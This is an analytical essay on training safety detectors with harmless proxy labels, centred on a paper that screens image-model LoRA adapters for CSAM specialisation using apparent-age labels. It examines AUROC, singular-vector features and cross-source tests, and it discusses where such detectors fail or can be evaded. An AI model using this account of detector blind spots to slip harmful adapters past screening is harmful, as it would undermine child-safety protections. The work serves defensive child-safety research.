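# Training safety detectors on harmless proxy attributes: does the training transfer to harmful targets?

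## Why safety detectors are trained on harmless substitutes

A safety detector is a classifier that scores items, such as pictures, messages or entire AI models, for some harmful property. People then block or review the items with high scores. Developers usually build a detector by collecting examples of harmful and harmless material and training a classifier to tell them apart. For some harms, they cannot collect harmful examples. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case, because most countries outlaw it and few organizations outside law enforcement may hold it. Some developers have therefore trained a detector on a harmless property that they expect to be related, such as the apparent age of people in ordinary pictures, hoping that the detector will also find the harmful property. The harmless property is called the proxy attribute, the harmful one is the target, and training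 on proxy labels alone is called proxy supervision.

### The screening problem

Users share image-generating models on websites such as CivitAI and Hugging Face, much of the time as adapters, which are small files of changes to an existing model. The usual kind is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Training a LoRA leaves the model's own weights unchanged and learns a correction ΔW = BA for each weight matrix W that the adapter modifies, where B and A are two thin matrices. A 768 × 768 matrix holds about 590,000 numbers, while a rank-16 correction to it needs about 25,000. The finished file is a few megabytes and makes a general image model good at one subject, style or face.

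Most adapters have innocent purposes, but some specialise a model for CSAM, and a platform would want to find those before anyone downloads them. Running an adapter and inspecting its images could break the law. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation without Generation* that the United States and several other jurisdictions prohibit attempts to generate CSAM, whatever the purpose. This check also would not scale, because users train hundreds of thousands of new adapters on CivitAI in a single month.

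A platform also can't rely on the uploader's description. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected the public records of 63,288 image adapters for *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* and found detailed training information for about a fifth. An uploader with something to hide also controls what the record contains. Lists of known bad files help detect exact copies but miss new or slightly altered files.

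That leaves detectors that examine the adapter itself, and these need training examples. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, describes who may hold, train on or generate CSAM under mainly American law. Law enforcement may do all three. Reporting hotlines may hold it and train on it. Companies that build or host AI generally may do none of them, though they can use hashes (digital fingerprints of known files) and in limited cases may extract numerical summaries from material they detect on their own services.

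### How much material there is

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline with legal permission to view and keep abuse imagery, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). Its analysts also describe the role of adapters. One dark web forum they examined in December 2025 offered 202 individual models, some trained on images of known victims. In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the counts as 6,310 and 4,512. Such counts depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, as the IWF notes in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

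American figures are far larger and need more careful interpretation. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. A "link" can be a chat or some other activity in which AI played a part. Amazon AI Services filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, which NCMEC says concerned possible CSAM in AI training datasets. These reports are weak evidence of what people generate. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted Amazon's statement that none of the 380,000 reports it had filed by the middle of 2025 involved AI-generated material. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000. Childlight, a research institute, used a similar figure in November 2026, and Tech Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (2026) relayed its researchers' warning that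 the reports are not confirmed cases. Only about 7,000 of the 2025 reports were classified as users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM.

### The premise

A developer trains a detector using only labels for a harmless property, C, then deploys it to find a harmful target, B. The developer assumes that a score that ranks items with C above items without it will do the same for B. Training doesn't ensure this, because it favours whatever features separate items with C from items without it. B plays a part only through the developer's belief about how the two properties are connected.

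The term "proxy supervision" comes from research on driving, where it meant something weaker. In *Learning with Proxy Supervision for End-To-End Visual Learning* (2017), Čermák and Angelova trained a neural network to predict from a car's front-camera image whether the car should stop for pedestrians and cyclists or go. The proxy labels were boxes around the people in the image, which the network also learned to predict during training. Training minimised a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks.

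Adding the boxes cut the network's error rate from about 22% of pictures to 3.0%. Without them, it tended to label every scene "go". Even boxes around cars, which have no direct bearing on whether a pedestrian is in danger, helped somewhat. After pretraining on the pedestrian boxes, the error was 3.6% with no further proxy labels, 3.2% with car boxes and 2.8% with pedestrian boxes.

All these networks also learned from stop/go labels, however. The smallest share of stop/go labels that Čermák and Angelova tried was 10%. With that share and every box, the error was about twice as high as with every stop/go label and 10% of the boxes, because "the direct supervision is the most useful". They never tested stop/go decisions from a network trained on boxes alone, so their result supports adding a proxy to the target labels but doesn't show whether a proxy can replace them. Africa and colleagues,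 who cite the driving paper for the idea, do replace the target labels. They train their adapter detector on apparent age, with no examples of the target.

They justify using a harmless stand-in by citing established practice in child-safety research, including the paper by Kale and colleagues. The argument there is strong but limited. Standard safety methods assume that researchers can inspect the harmful data and provoke the harmful output. Child-safety researchers can do neither, so they must study a substitute or nothing at all. Kale and colleagues wanted to know whether an image model can combine two concepts that appeared only separately in its training data, as a model might combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography. They trained models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in eyeglasses, with no picture showing both, and the models could generate blonde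 people in eyeglasses.

The test with hair and glasses is good evidence about image models, because the question is whether they can combine concepts in general, and hair and glasses test that ability too. A detector, however, has to respond to the particular content of its target, and success with one harmless pair of concepts doesn't show that it will. Kale and colleagues write of prompt and output classifiers that "accurate classifiers require offender data."

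### Ranking and deciding

Most detectors in this field are either weight-space detectors or probes. A weight-space detector examines the numbers in the adapter file without running the model. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing its output. Suriyakumar and colleagues obtain activations from an image model by feeding it random noise and stopping before it renders a picture.

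Either kind of detector produces a score, and the most common measure of how well the scores work is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The premise is that a high AUROC for C comes with a high AUROC for B.

To act on a detector's scores, a platform also needs a threshold, a score above which it flags an item. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that score above the threshold. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a detector can rank items very well and still be useless at the chosen threshold.

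Suppose a platform screens 1,000 adapters, ten of them harmful. The harmful ones score between 0.30 and 0.40. Of the 990 harmless ones, 980 score below 0.30 and the other ten score between 0.40 and 0.45. Each harmful adapter outranks 980 of the 990 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.99. But the developer set the threshold at 0.50, which seemed safe because every training item with the proxy attribute scored above 0.70. The detector therefore flags nothing and misses all ten harmful adapters. With a threshold of 0.30, it would catch all ten and raise ten false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 1%.

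Nobody could know that 0.30 was the right threshold without scores from some harmful adapters. The platform could instead review the top 2% of scores, which would work here, but it couldn't tell how many harmful adapters scored lower. With 100,000 harmless uploads a month, a 1% false-positive rate also means someone has to check 1,000 harmless files a month.

Real results also show the gap between ranking and deciding. Africa and colleagues sorted harmless adapters into seven subject categories with an AUROC of 0.976 but a balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers averaged over the categories) of only 0.761.

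### How a proxy can be related to its target

The plausibility of the premise depends on how C is connected to B. CSAM involves both a child and sexual content, while an ordinary picture of a child has only the first. A detector that recognises only apparent age can still score well. Suppose there are 10,000 adapters, of which 200 depict children and four of those 200 are specialised for CSAM. A perfect age detector ranks the 200 above all the rest. Even if it cannot tell the four from the other 196, its AUROC for CSAM is 0.99, since 9,800 of the 9,996 harmless adapters rank below them. Yet if it flags all 200, 196 of the flags fall on people who trained harmless adapters, for example on picture-book illustrations. A more informative test compares only the adapters that depict children, and on that test this detector does no better than chance. It could do even worse, because an adapter that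 has learned both components together may not carry the same trace of age as one trained on ordinary faces.

Adult pornography is a milder substitute that shares the target's sexual content. In many places it is legal for adults to possess, so researchers can train on large amounts of it. This training doesn't teach a detector the distinction that matters most to a platform that permits adult material but forbids anything involving minors. Even if the training transfers perfectly, the detector will flag both, and the platform will still have to separate them.

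A proxy can also be a surface marker, something that tends to accompany the target without being part of it or resembling it. One example is a stock phrase that often appears in dangerous instructions. Such phrases are appealing because they are easy to label automatically. But the association holds only in the kind of text where the developer observed it. A news report may quote the phrase, and dangerous instructions may not contain it.

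### What different tests measure

Researchers say a detector generalises based on quite different tests. The easiest test uses new examples of the proxy from the same sources. In five-fold cross-validation, for instance, the researcher divides the data into five parts, trains the detector on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for testing. A good result rules out simple memorisation, but the detector may still rely on a shortcut present throughout the data, such as a difference in image quality or training settings between the two classes.

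A harder test is to score the detector on a source of the proxy that was left out of its training. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained adapters on several ordinary image datasets and three of adult pornography, then trained the detector without one dataset of each kind and scored it on adapters from those datasets. They had reason to worry that a detector would learn shortcuts. On two of their three base models, a classifier using compressed raw weights could tell apart adapters from two datasets of the same kind, even though the datasets did not differ in pornographic content. Among adapters they collected from CivitAI, a classifier using only the size of each layer's changes did about as well as the one using raw weights, apparently because makers of pornographic adapters tend to use different training settings. Even the test on left-out datasets is not conclusive, because the raw-weight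 classifier did better on it than the method based on noise and activations on those same two base models.

Both of these tests stay within C, but the premise concerns B. Testing it directly means training on the proxy alone and then scoring real examples of the target, which requires the cooperation of a body with legal authority to hold them. Suriyakumar and colleagues obtained scores on real CSAM adapters through such bodies, with 18, 34 and 74 adapters for the three base models. But their classifier was trained partly on CSAM adapters, so the result measures how well a detector finds the target after learning from it. It does not show whether a detector trained only on adult pornography would have found the same adapters.

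## Apparent age as the training label: the UK AI Security Institute's adapter detector

Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published their adapter detector in July 2026. None of the roughly 4,730 adapters they trained for the work was related to abuse. British law partly explains this. In December 2025, AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* noted that the law made no exception for testing models, so most companies relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

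Nearly all the evidence in the paper concerns whether an adapter's weights reveal the subject of its training pictures. Only a few of the tests bear on the separate question of whether a classifier trained on a harmless subject will also find a harmful one.

### The direction an adapter adds

An adapter changes a weight matrix W by adding ΔW = BA to it. When the layer receives an input vector x, the adapter therefore adds ΔWx to the layer's output. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

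ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This sum is the singular value decomposition. Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, and the strongest piece comes first. A piece multiplies the amount of x that lies along v by σ and adds the result to the output along u. The leading left singular vector, u₁, is the output direction of the adapter's strongest change. Africa and colleagues use it to summarize the adapter.

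They justify the choice with an idealised adapter that has learned one concept. Such an adapter needs some cue in its input that marks when the concept is relevant, and something to add to the output when the cue is present. If the vector a is the cue and w is the output direction, the simplest update that does both is

ΔW = γwaᵀ, so that ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w.

Here aᵀx measures how strongly the cue is present, and γ sets the strength of the update. The update moves the output only along w, whatever the input. This matrix is a single piece of the kind described above, with strength |γ|‖w‖‖a‖, so its u₁ is w scaled to length one.

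If w = (3, 4), a = (4, 3) and γ = 1, the update is the matrix with rows (12, 9) and (16, 12). The input (1, 0) gives (12, 16), which is four times w, and the input (0, 1) gives (9, 12), which is three times w. The input (3, −4) is at right angles to the cue a, so it gives zero. Since w and a both have length 5, σ₁ is 25, u₁ is (0.6, 0.8) and v₁ is (0.8, 0.6).

Halving every entry gives rows (6, 4.5) and (8, 6). The strength drops to 12.5, but u₁ is still (0.6, 0.8). In general, multiplying a matrix by c multiplies every strength by |c| and leaves the directions unchanged, except that a negative c flips a sign. The sign carries no information, so the researchers align signs before comparing adapters. Changing the cue also leaves u₁ unchanged. With a = (0, 5), the rows become (0, 15) and (0, 20), and the output direction is still (0.6, 0.8).

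The measurements match the algebra. One age detector had an AUROC of 0.992 on unmodified adapters. Its AUROC was the same after Africa and colleagues multiplied the weights by four or by a quarter, and 0.985 after they added random noise as large as the weights themselves. They also found two moderately effective evasion techniques but withheld the details.

Random initialization gives another reason to prefer the output side. Training starts with B at zero and A set to a random matrix A₀. After the first training step on B, the update is proportional to w(A₀ᵀA₀a)ᵀ, so the random matrix changes the cue a but leaves the output direction w intact. In the example, suppose two people train adapters on the same concept, starting from A₀ = (1, 1) and A₀ = (1, −1). After one step, apart from step size and sign, the first person's update has rows (21, 21) and (28, 28), and the second's has rows (3,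 −3) and (4, −4). The matrices look unrelated, but u₁ is (0.6, 0.8) for both.

This derivation covers only the first step, but the results fit it. On a task with seven subject categories, classifiers using u₁ reached an AUROC of 0.979, against 0.822 for v₁, and using both gave no improvement. The same randomness affected a study of flaws in scanned tissue slides. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) reports that distances between adapters' weights did not track what the adapters did, largely because each training run started from a different random projection.

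Unlike the one-concept model, real adapters often change related or incidental concepts along with the intended one, as Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*. If the main piece has strength τ and everything else forms a matrix R, whose strongest piece has strength ‖R‖, then the sine of the angle between u₁ and the intended direction is at most ‖R‖/(τ − ‖R‖). With τ = 25 and ‖R‖ = 5, the bound is 0.25, which limits the angle to about 14 degrees. Once ‖R‖ reaches half of τ, the bound is 1 and no longer limits the angle.

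This matters when the target combines two concepts. An adapter specialised for CSAM has learned about both children and sexual content. Its u₁ could represent the combination, or mostly one component. The derivation doesn't establish which, and it gives no reason to expect u₁ to lie near the direction for ordinary pictures of children's faces.

### The adapters and their labels

The main experiment used 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image model, and each adapter learned one concept. Three hundred each learned faces of one apparent age group, and another 300 each learned one genus of animal from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The rest covered birds, scenes and objects (100 each), textures (47) and land cover seen from above (10).

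Africa and colleagues randomised the rank, learning rate, optimiser and caption style for each adapter. This was a sensible precaution, because the size of each layer's changes had separated pornographic adapters from others well on CivitAI.

They extracted u₁ from 16 value projection matrices in the model's cross-attention layers, through which the text prompt influences the picture. These matrices take the encoded prompt as input and pass their output to the part of the model that forms the image. Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, had already found that a single cross-attention matrix was enough to classify adapters into ten kinds of subject with 97% accuracy. They placed the 16 extracted vectors end to end, giving 12,480 numbers per adapter, and fed these to a simple classifier, usually logistic regression.

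The age labels come from a dataset that Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024) assembled for *AI-Face* to study bias in detectors of fake faces. "Child" means 0 to 14, "youth" 15 to 24 and "adult" 25 to 44. The labels record perceived age, and a classifier assigned them to the generated faces, which don't depict real people. Lin and colleagues checked the classifier on pictures where its labels differed from another dataset's. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 86% of the pictures in one comparison and 77% in the other. These were deliberately hard cases, so accuracy on typical pictures should be higher.

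The class boundaries are a bigger problem than the errors. The legal line is at 18, in the middle of the "youth" class, so a detector that learned these classes perfectly would put a 16-year-old in the same class as a 24-year-old.

The label also covers only one component of the target. Africa and colleagues cite *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) as a precedent for harmless proxies, but the proxy in that paper, a child wearing glasses, combined two properties. A detector trained only on apparent age can't show what happens to the child component when something else accompanies it.

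### Performance on the proxy

With more than two classes, the usual score is the mean of the AUROCs for each class against all the others. On this measure, the detector scored 0.993 for telling child, youth and adult adapters apart, which is the result that concerns age. It scored 0.987 for telling genera apart and 0.976 over the seven categories. In the seven-category task, adapters trained on faces scored 0.998 against everything else, but that measures only whether the detector can tell faces from birds and landscapes.

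With 12,480 numbers per adapter and fewer than a thousand adapters, a classifier can easily find patterns that are accidents of the sample. Africa and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the labels and, separately, by replacing the features with random ones. The seven-category AUROC fell to 0.50 and 0.51, about chance level, so the procedure does not produce good scores when there is no signal. But shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and other features that happen to accompany age in the training pictures, so this control can't show whether the classifier detects age or one of those features.

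Other checks tested whether the detector relied on particular shortcuts. When the researchers tried to predict the training settings from u₁, they scored 0.51 for rank, 0.55 for learning rate and 0.43 for optimiser, all close to chance. Subject recovery was 1.00 with random captions and 0.99 with real ones, so the detector was evidently picking up something in the pictures.

Differences between image sources could explain part of the age result. Africa and colleagues argue that they can't, because all three classes came from one dataset, but that dataset, AI-Face, pools 28 subsets and 37 methods of generating or altering faces. Lin and colleagues show that some generators, such as StarGAN and Midjourney, leave distinctive traces in the fine structure of their images. If one generator's faces skew young, a detector could score well partly by recognising that generator. Africa and colleagues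 used only synthetic faces, which doesn't rule this out, and they don't report how the generators were distributed across the age classes. I expect age itself accounts for most of a score as high as 0.993, but the paper doesn't establish how much.

The comparison with Suriyakumar and colleagues' activation probing was mixed. The weights did better on age (0.993 against 0.967) and much better on genus (0.987 against 0.860). Probing did better on birds, scenes and textures, and was slightly ahead over the seven categories (0.986 against 0.976). Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone on the 860 adapters with both kinds of score, where balanced accuracy was 0.743 for weights, 0.816 for activations and about 0.90 for the combination. A platform with the computing power to run the models would therefore have good reason to use both, but it would lose the main practical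 advantage of u₁, which needs only some linear algebra on an ordinary processor.

### A new detector for every base model

The abstract describes the method as one that "generalizes across base models", which is true of the procedure but not of a trained classifier. Africa and colleagues repeated the procedure on two newer image models, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, and got similar results, but they had to train new adapters and a new classifier each time because the models differ in the number and size of their layers. An adapter yields 12,480 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 83,200 for SDXL and 58,368 for FLUX.1-schnell, so a classifier built for one model's adapters cannot accept another's as input.

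| Base model | Age AUROC | Genus AUROC | Seven-category AUROC | Model family's share of hosted adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.976 | 4.0% |
| SDXL | 0.987 | 0.940 | 0.997 | 18.5% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.978 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 68.7% |

The last column is based on records the team collected for 63,288 public adapters. Few of those adapters still use the model on which the team ran most of its detailed tests. The FLUX figure covers every variant in that family, but the team tested only one.

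A new detector for harmless subjects needs fairly few training adapters. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, three per category gave an AUROC of about 0.87, and 80 gave about 0.97. Evidence that a detector works on the harmful target is harder to replace. Even if a body with legal authority found that the age detector for one base model ranked real CSAM adapters well, someone would need to repeat the test for the next base model, because its detector would be a different classifier.

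### Birds from another dataset

Africa and colleagues recognised a weakness in the seven-category task. Each category came from its own dataset, so a classifier could succeed by learning which dataset an adapter's pictures came from. They used birds to check for this, because birds appeared both in CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, and in iNaturalist, as a genus of woodpeckers. They trained a detector to tell birds from everything else using birds from only one of these sources, then scored it on birds from the other.

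The AUROC was 0.957 with both sources in training, 0.77 for training on CUB-200 and testing on the woodpeckers, and 0.85 for the reverse.

They conclude that u₁ carries information about the subject and not merely the dataset, and the scores are far enough above 0.5 to support that. The losses on new sources matter just as much. A random non-bird adapter scores higher than a random bird adapter about 4% of the time when sources are pooled, but 15% or 23% of the time when the bird adapters come from a new source. This rate rose even though the concept, base model and training procedure stayed the same and the same team made the adapters.

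Some of the drop may reflect the choice of birds, since woodpeckers are a narrow group and CUB-200 covers many species. Too few training examples is a less likely cause, because the detector needed only about 80 adapters per category to approach its best score. The negative examples may also have contributed. They included butterflies from iNaturalist, so a detector trained on CUB-200 birds could have learned to treat features typical of iNaturalist photographs as evidence against birds. That would help explain why the detector did worst on the woodpeckers.

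None of these explanations is reassuring for a detector of CSAM. Real adapters would differ from the training set in source and in the range of people shown, and the detector's negative examples would be adult faces from the same collection as its child faces. The paper has no equivalent test for age, which would mean training the detector using AI-Face and then scoring adapters trained on another collection of faces with known ages. That test would have been lawful, and it is the missing experiment I'd most like to see. The bird result doesn't show how much performance would drop for age, but it does show that a score of 0.993 within a single collection is a poor guide to performance outside it.

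### No confident label on unrelated adapters

Most uploads to a platform have nothing to do with the target, so a useful detector must not flag them. Africa and colleagues applied the classifier trained on child, youth and adult faces to 627 harmless adapters of other subjects. The classifier has no "none of these" option, so its probabilities for the three ages always sum to 1, and its least confident output is one third for each. The researchers counted any class probability above 0.7 as a confident label.

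There were none in 627. The largest of the three probabilities averaged 0.367, barely above one third. The SDXL version also gave no confident label on 627 adapters, with an average of 0.40. (The seven-category benchmark contains only 357 adapters outside the age and genus groups, and the paper doesn't explain the larger count. The team also found no confident label among all 657 of the benchmark's adapters without an age label, so little depends on it.)

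They then tried 100 adapters trained on people, without age labels. The detector again produced no confident labels, and the average was 0.40. They take this as evidence that the detector responds to age and not to faces in general.

On that reading the result is good news, because a detector that treated every portrait as a possible child would be useless on a platform full of celebrity and character adapters, and this one flagged none of the 100. But zero alarms in a sample of this size is compatible with a low but real false-alarm rate, and birds, textures and land cover are easy cases. The difficult harmless cases for a CSAM detector are adult pornography, which the researchers did not test, and lawful adapters of children, which a working age detector should flag.

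The same result also suggests that the detector may not have learned apparent age in general. If it had, it should have recognised many of the 100 person adapters as adult with some confidence, because everyone in a photograph has an apparent age, whether or not a dataset records it. It recognised none. Perhaps it works only on adapters trained on AI-Face pictures, which are all tightly cropped faces. In that case it might also miss an adapter trained on abuse images, and a platform would see the same absence of alarms that looked encouraging on birds and textures.

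This is a serious possibility because of how linear classifiers work. Logistic regression scores each class with a learned weighted sum of the inputs. If a new adapter's u₁ has little overlap with the directions that separated the ages in training, the three scores come out nearly equal and each probability lands near one third. That can happen because the adapter depicts woodpeckers, or because it depicts a child in some way the training set never covered.

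The published figures don't show which reading is right. An uncertain score would be correct for an adapter trained on people of many ages, and Africa and colleagues don't describe the ages of the people in theirs. The scores may also have ranked younger subjects above older ones while staying below 0.7, in which case a lower threshold might make the detector work. Africa and colleagues couldn't measure this without age labels. I think the results on the person adapters are some evidence against transfer, because these adapters were the closest thing in the paper to a new population with the proxy attribute, and the detector did not respond to them.

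A platform could try to cover such gaps with novelty detection, which uses no labels and flags adapters unlike those it has already seen. The researchers tested this by leaving out one category at a time and checking whether its adapters stood out. Textures and scenes did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.92. The age adapters scored 0.49, about chance, even though they were among the easiest to identify with labels. Africa and colleagues conclude that finding the safety-relevant attribute requires supervision, and the results support this. If the age detector failed to respond to the target, there would therefore be little reason to expect novelty detection to catch what it missed.

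### The claim and the authors' limitation

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* says in its abstract that the results indicate "harmful LoRAs could be screened directly from their weights", and its conclusion presents u₁ as a way to screen harmful adapters "from proxy supervision alone". But the detector was not used to score any CSAM adapters. The limitations section begins, "We test only on benign proxies", and adds that abstention on harmless content does not guarantee generalisation to adapters that combine children and sexual content. Even the paper's most direct argument for transfer, a test on adapters trained with mixed adult and child pictures, covers only the proxy attribute.

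The abstract is defensible if it means only that weights contain enough information for screening. The seven-category results support that for ordinary subjects, and Duszenko and Bielak offer some evidence for sexual ones. They trained 80 adapters on sexually explicit anime and manga pictures and 80 on neutral subjects, and a classifier using the raw weights of one layer distinguished the two groups with 98% accuracy. That figure probably overstates how well the classifier detects sexual content. The test set had only about 32 adapters, and the researchers picked the layer that did best in evaluation. The neutral pictures also came from ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, so the classifier may have been separating drawings from photographs. The researchers could train on the kind of content they wanted to find because it was lawful to hold.

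"From proxy supervision alone" is a much stronger claim, and there is little evidence for it. It is true only if the age signal remains detectable when the pictures come from a different source, when sexual content is added, and despite whatever else distinguishes real offenders' adapters from a laboratory's. In the bird test, performance fell substantially when the picture source changed, although the kinds of bird changed too. The paper contains no test of adding a second property, even a harmless one such as glasses.

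Africa and colleagues hope that trust-and-safety teams and law enforcement will evaluate the method in more realistic settings. This is feasible, since Suriyakumar and colleagues have already obtained scores on real CSAM adapters through bodies allowed to hold them. AISI also described legislation, introduced in November 2025, under which the British government could authorise a small number of organisations to test whether models can generate CSAM. The age detector is particularly easy to share with such organisations because the version for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has only 12,480 learned weights per class and needs no image to produce a score.

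## Mixed training sets: what a rising detector score shows

Africa and colleagues base their case for transfer mainly on adapters trained on pictures of both adults and children. They trained 270 of these for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 30 adapters at each of nine mixing levels, from 10% child pictures and 90% adult pictures to the reverse. They then scored all 270 with the age detector, which had learned only from adapters that were each trained on a single age group.

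The child probability rose steadily with the share of child pictures (Spearman correlation 0.94) and passed the midpoint at a share of about 55%. Africa and colleagues call this result "direct, generation-free evidence for the proxy-supervision premise". But all 270 adapters were harmless, so the claim depends on what a rising score on harmless mixtures can show about harmful adapters.

### A correlation between rankings

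Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree. Here, one ranks the adapters by their share of child pictures, ranks them again by the detector's child probability, and takes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means that the two orders match exactly, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

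where n is the number of adapters and d is the difference between an adapter's two ranks.

Suppose a detector gives five adapters with child shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% child probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.85. The orders match, so every d is zero and ρ is 1, even though the probability changes little at either end and jumps in the middle. If the two highest probabilities were swapped, two of the differences would be 1, and ρ would be 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing medical AI, gives the example of a blood-pressure drug for which each increase in dose lowers the pressure further, but by less than the one before. The dose and the drop in pressure match perfectly in rank but fit a straight line poorly.

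A correlation of 0.94 therefore means that adapters with more child pictures nearly always scored higher. The correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores were. Five probabilities rising steadily from 0.021 to 0.025 would give a ρ of 1, though no platform would act on scores that low.

The crossing point is the more practical figure for a platform. A platform that flagged every adapter scoring above the midpoint would miss the typical adapter trained on equal numbers of children and adults. At the 0.7 threshold that Africa and colleagues used for confident labels, it would miss some adapters trained mostly on children.

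The crossing at 55% rather than 50% probably doesn't matter much. The detector has three classes, so any probability it assigns to "youth" leaves less for "child" and "adult". If youth gets 0.1, child reaches 0.5 only once adult has fallen to 0.4. The youth probabilities could also indicate how the detector learned age. A detector that had learned age as a continuous scale might label an even mixture of children and adults as youth, while one that had learned three unrelated categories would split its probability between child and adult.

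### Every mixture lies between the training classes

The detector was trained on adapters from both ends of this range, those trained only on adults and those trained only on children, and the mixtures fall in between. A rising score shows that the detector interpolates sensibly along the proxy attribute. This is useful to know, but it doesn't test the premise of proxy supervision, which is that the detector will also work on harmful adapters outside this range.

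Africa and colleagues checked that the detector's score rises as the training set shifts from pictures of adults to pictures of children. An adapter specialised for CSAM has also learned sexual content, which is absent from both ends of this range, so the scores along the range don't determine the score for that adapter. The adapter at the child end, which Africa and colleagues describe as the "safety-relevant end" of the axis, was trained on ordinary pictures of children.

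Such a curve is not specific to age, either. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated the mixture of harmless texts used to fine-tune a language model from its weights before and after fine-tuning and a small labelled sample from the same sources. The categories included news topics and the star ratings of reviews. On BERT, an older language model, their best version, which had learned from other models with known mixtures, was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per category over four datasets. A simpler version that had not learned from other models was off by 8.6 points, and always guessing equal shares was off by 15.4. If the share of sports stories or two-star reviews leaves a measurable trace in a model's weights, a trace of the share of child pictures does not indicate anything specific to child safety.

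The mixture test by Africa and colleagues showed that their detector gives consistent scores to adapters trained on mixed sets as well as pure ones, at least for faces that probably came from the same collection as its training data. If it had recognised only pure adapters and given erratic scores to the rest, it would have been of little use on a platform where people train on whatever pictures they have.

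### A model of a mixed adapter

A small model makes the objection more precise. It is an illustration offered here and doesn't come from any of the papers. Suppose that adult pictures push a layer's output along a direction w_A and child pictures push it along w_C. Both directions have length one, and they are at right angles. Suppose also that the same input cue, a, sets off both. If p is the share of child pictures, the adapter's update is

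ΔW = [(1 − p)w_A + p w_C]aᵀ.

The detector's input, u₁, is the output direction of the adapter's strongest change. This update has only one output direction, so u₁ is the vector in square brackets scaled to length one. Let the score be the child component of u₁ minus the adult component:

score = (2p − 1)/√(p² + (1 − p)²).

The score is −0.88 at p = 0.1, −0.53 at 0.3, 0 at 0.5, 0.53 at 0.7 and 0.88 at 0.9. It rises at every step, so its Spearman correlation with p is 1. If adult pictures had 1.22 times the effect of child pictures, the score would cross zero at p = 0.55.

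This calculation uses no information about age or abuse, so any two subjects whose directions a detector can separate, such as woodpeckers and butterflies, would produce the same curve.

The shape of the curve does carry some information, however, because it depends on the cues. Suppose the cues for adult and child pictures are also at right angles to each other. The update then consists of two separate pieces with strengths 1 − p and p, and u₁ is the direction of the stronger one. This direction is w_A for p below 0.5 and w_C for p above 0.5, so the score jumps from −1 to 1. Africa and colleagues prove the same result in their appendix for two adapters merged into one. If the cues partly overlap, the curve is continuous but steeper than with identical cues. At p = 0.4, for example, the score is −0.28 with identical cues, −0.48 with cues 60 degrees apart and −1 with cues at right angles.

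The layers that Africa and colleagues used take the encoded text prompt as input, so the cues depend on the captions. Pictures with the same caption share a cue, but captions that mention age would make the cues differ by age.

The reported Spearman correlation of 0.94 means that some adapters must have had intermediate scores. If every score were either low or high, the correlation over nine equal levels could not exceed about 0.87, wherever the switches occurred. Intermediate scores fit a model in which adult and child pictures largely share a cue. But the detector combines u₁ from 16 layers, and the combined score would also rise gradually if each layer switched abruptly at a different share. The smooth curve is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside any one layer.

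The model also assumes that training on a mixture gives the weighted average of what separate training runs would give. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, tested this on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They compared models trained on mixtures of mathematics and code with weighted averages of models trained on each subject alone. After 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the averaged models' scores were 104% of the mixture-trained models' scores on mathematics and 97% on code. After 50 billion tokens, when the weights had moved much further, the figures were 79% and 75%. Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025), in *Merge to Mix*, also warn that averaging can fail to approximate training on a mixture.

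The error was largest for code when it made up a small part of the data. After 50 billion tokens at a 20% share of code, the directly trained model scored 27.4 on code and the averaged model 14.3. If image adapters behave similarly, a minority subject may leave a stronger trace than its share suggests. A detector score can still follow the share when averaging fails. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly linear relation between share and score in language models trained on mixtures that include harmful data, even though the updates were not close to weighted averages.

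### Other content in the same adapter

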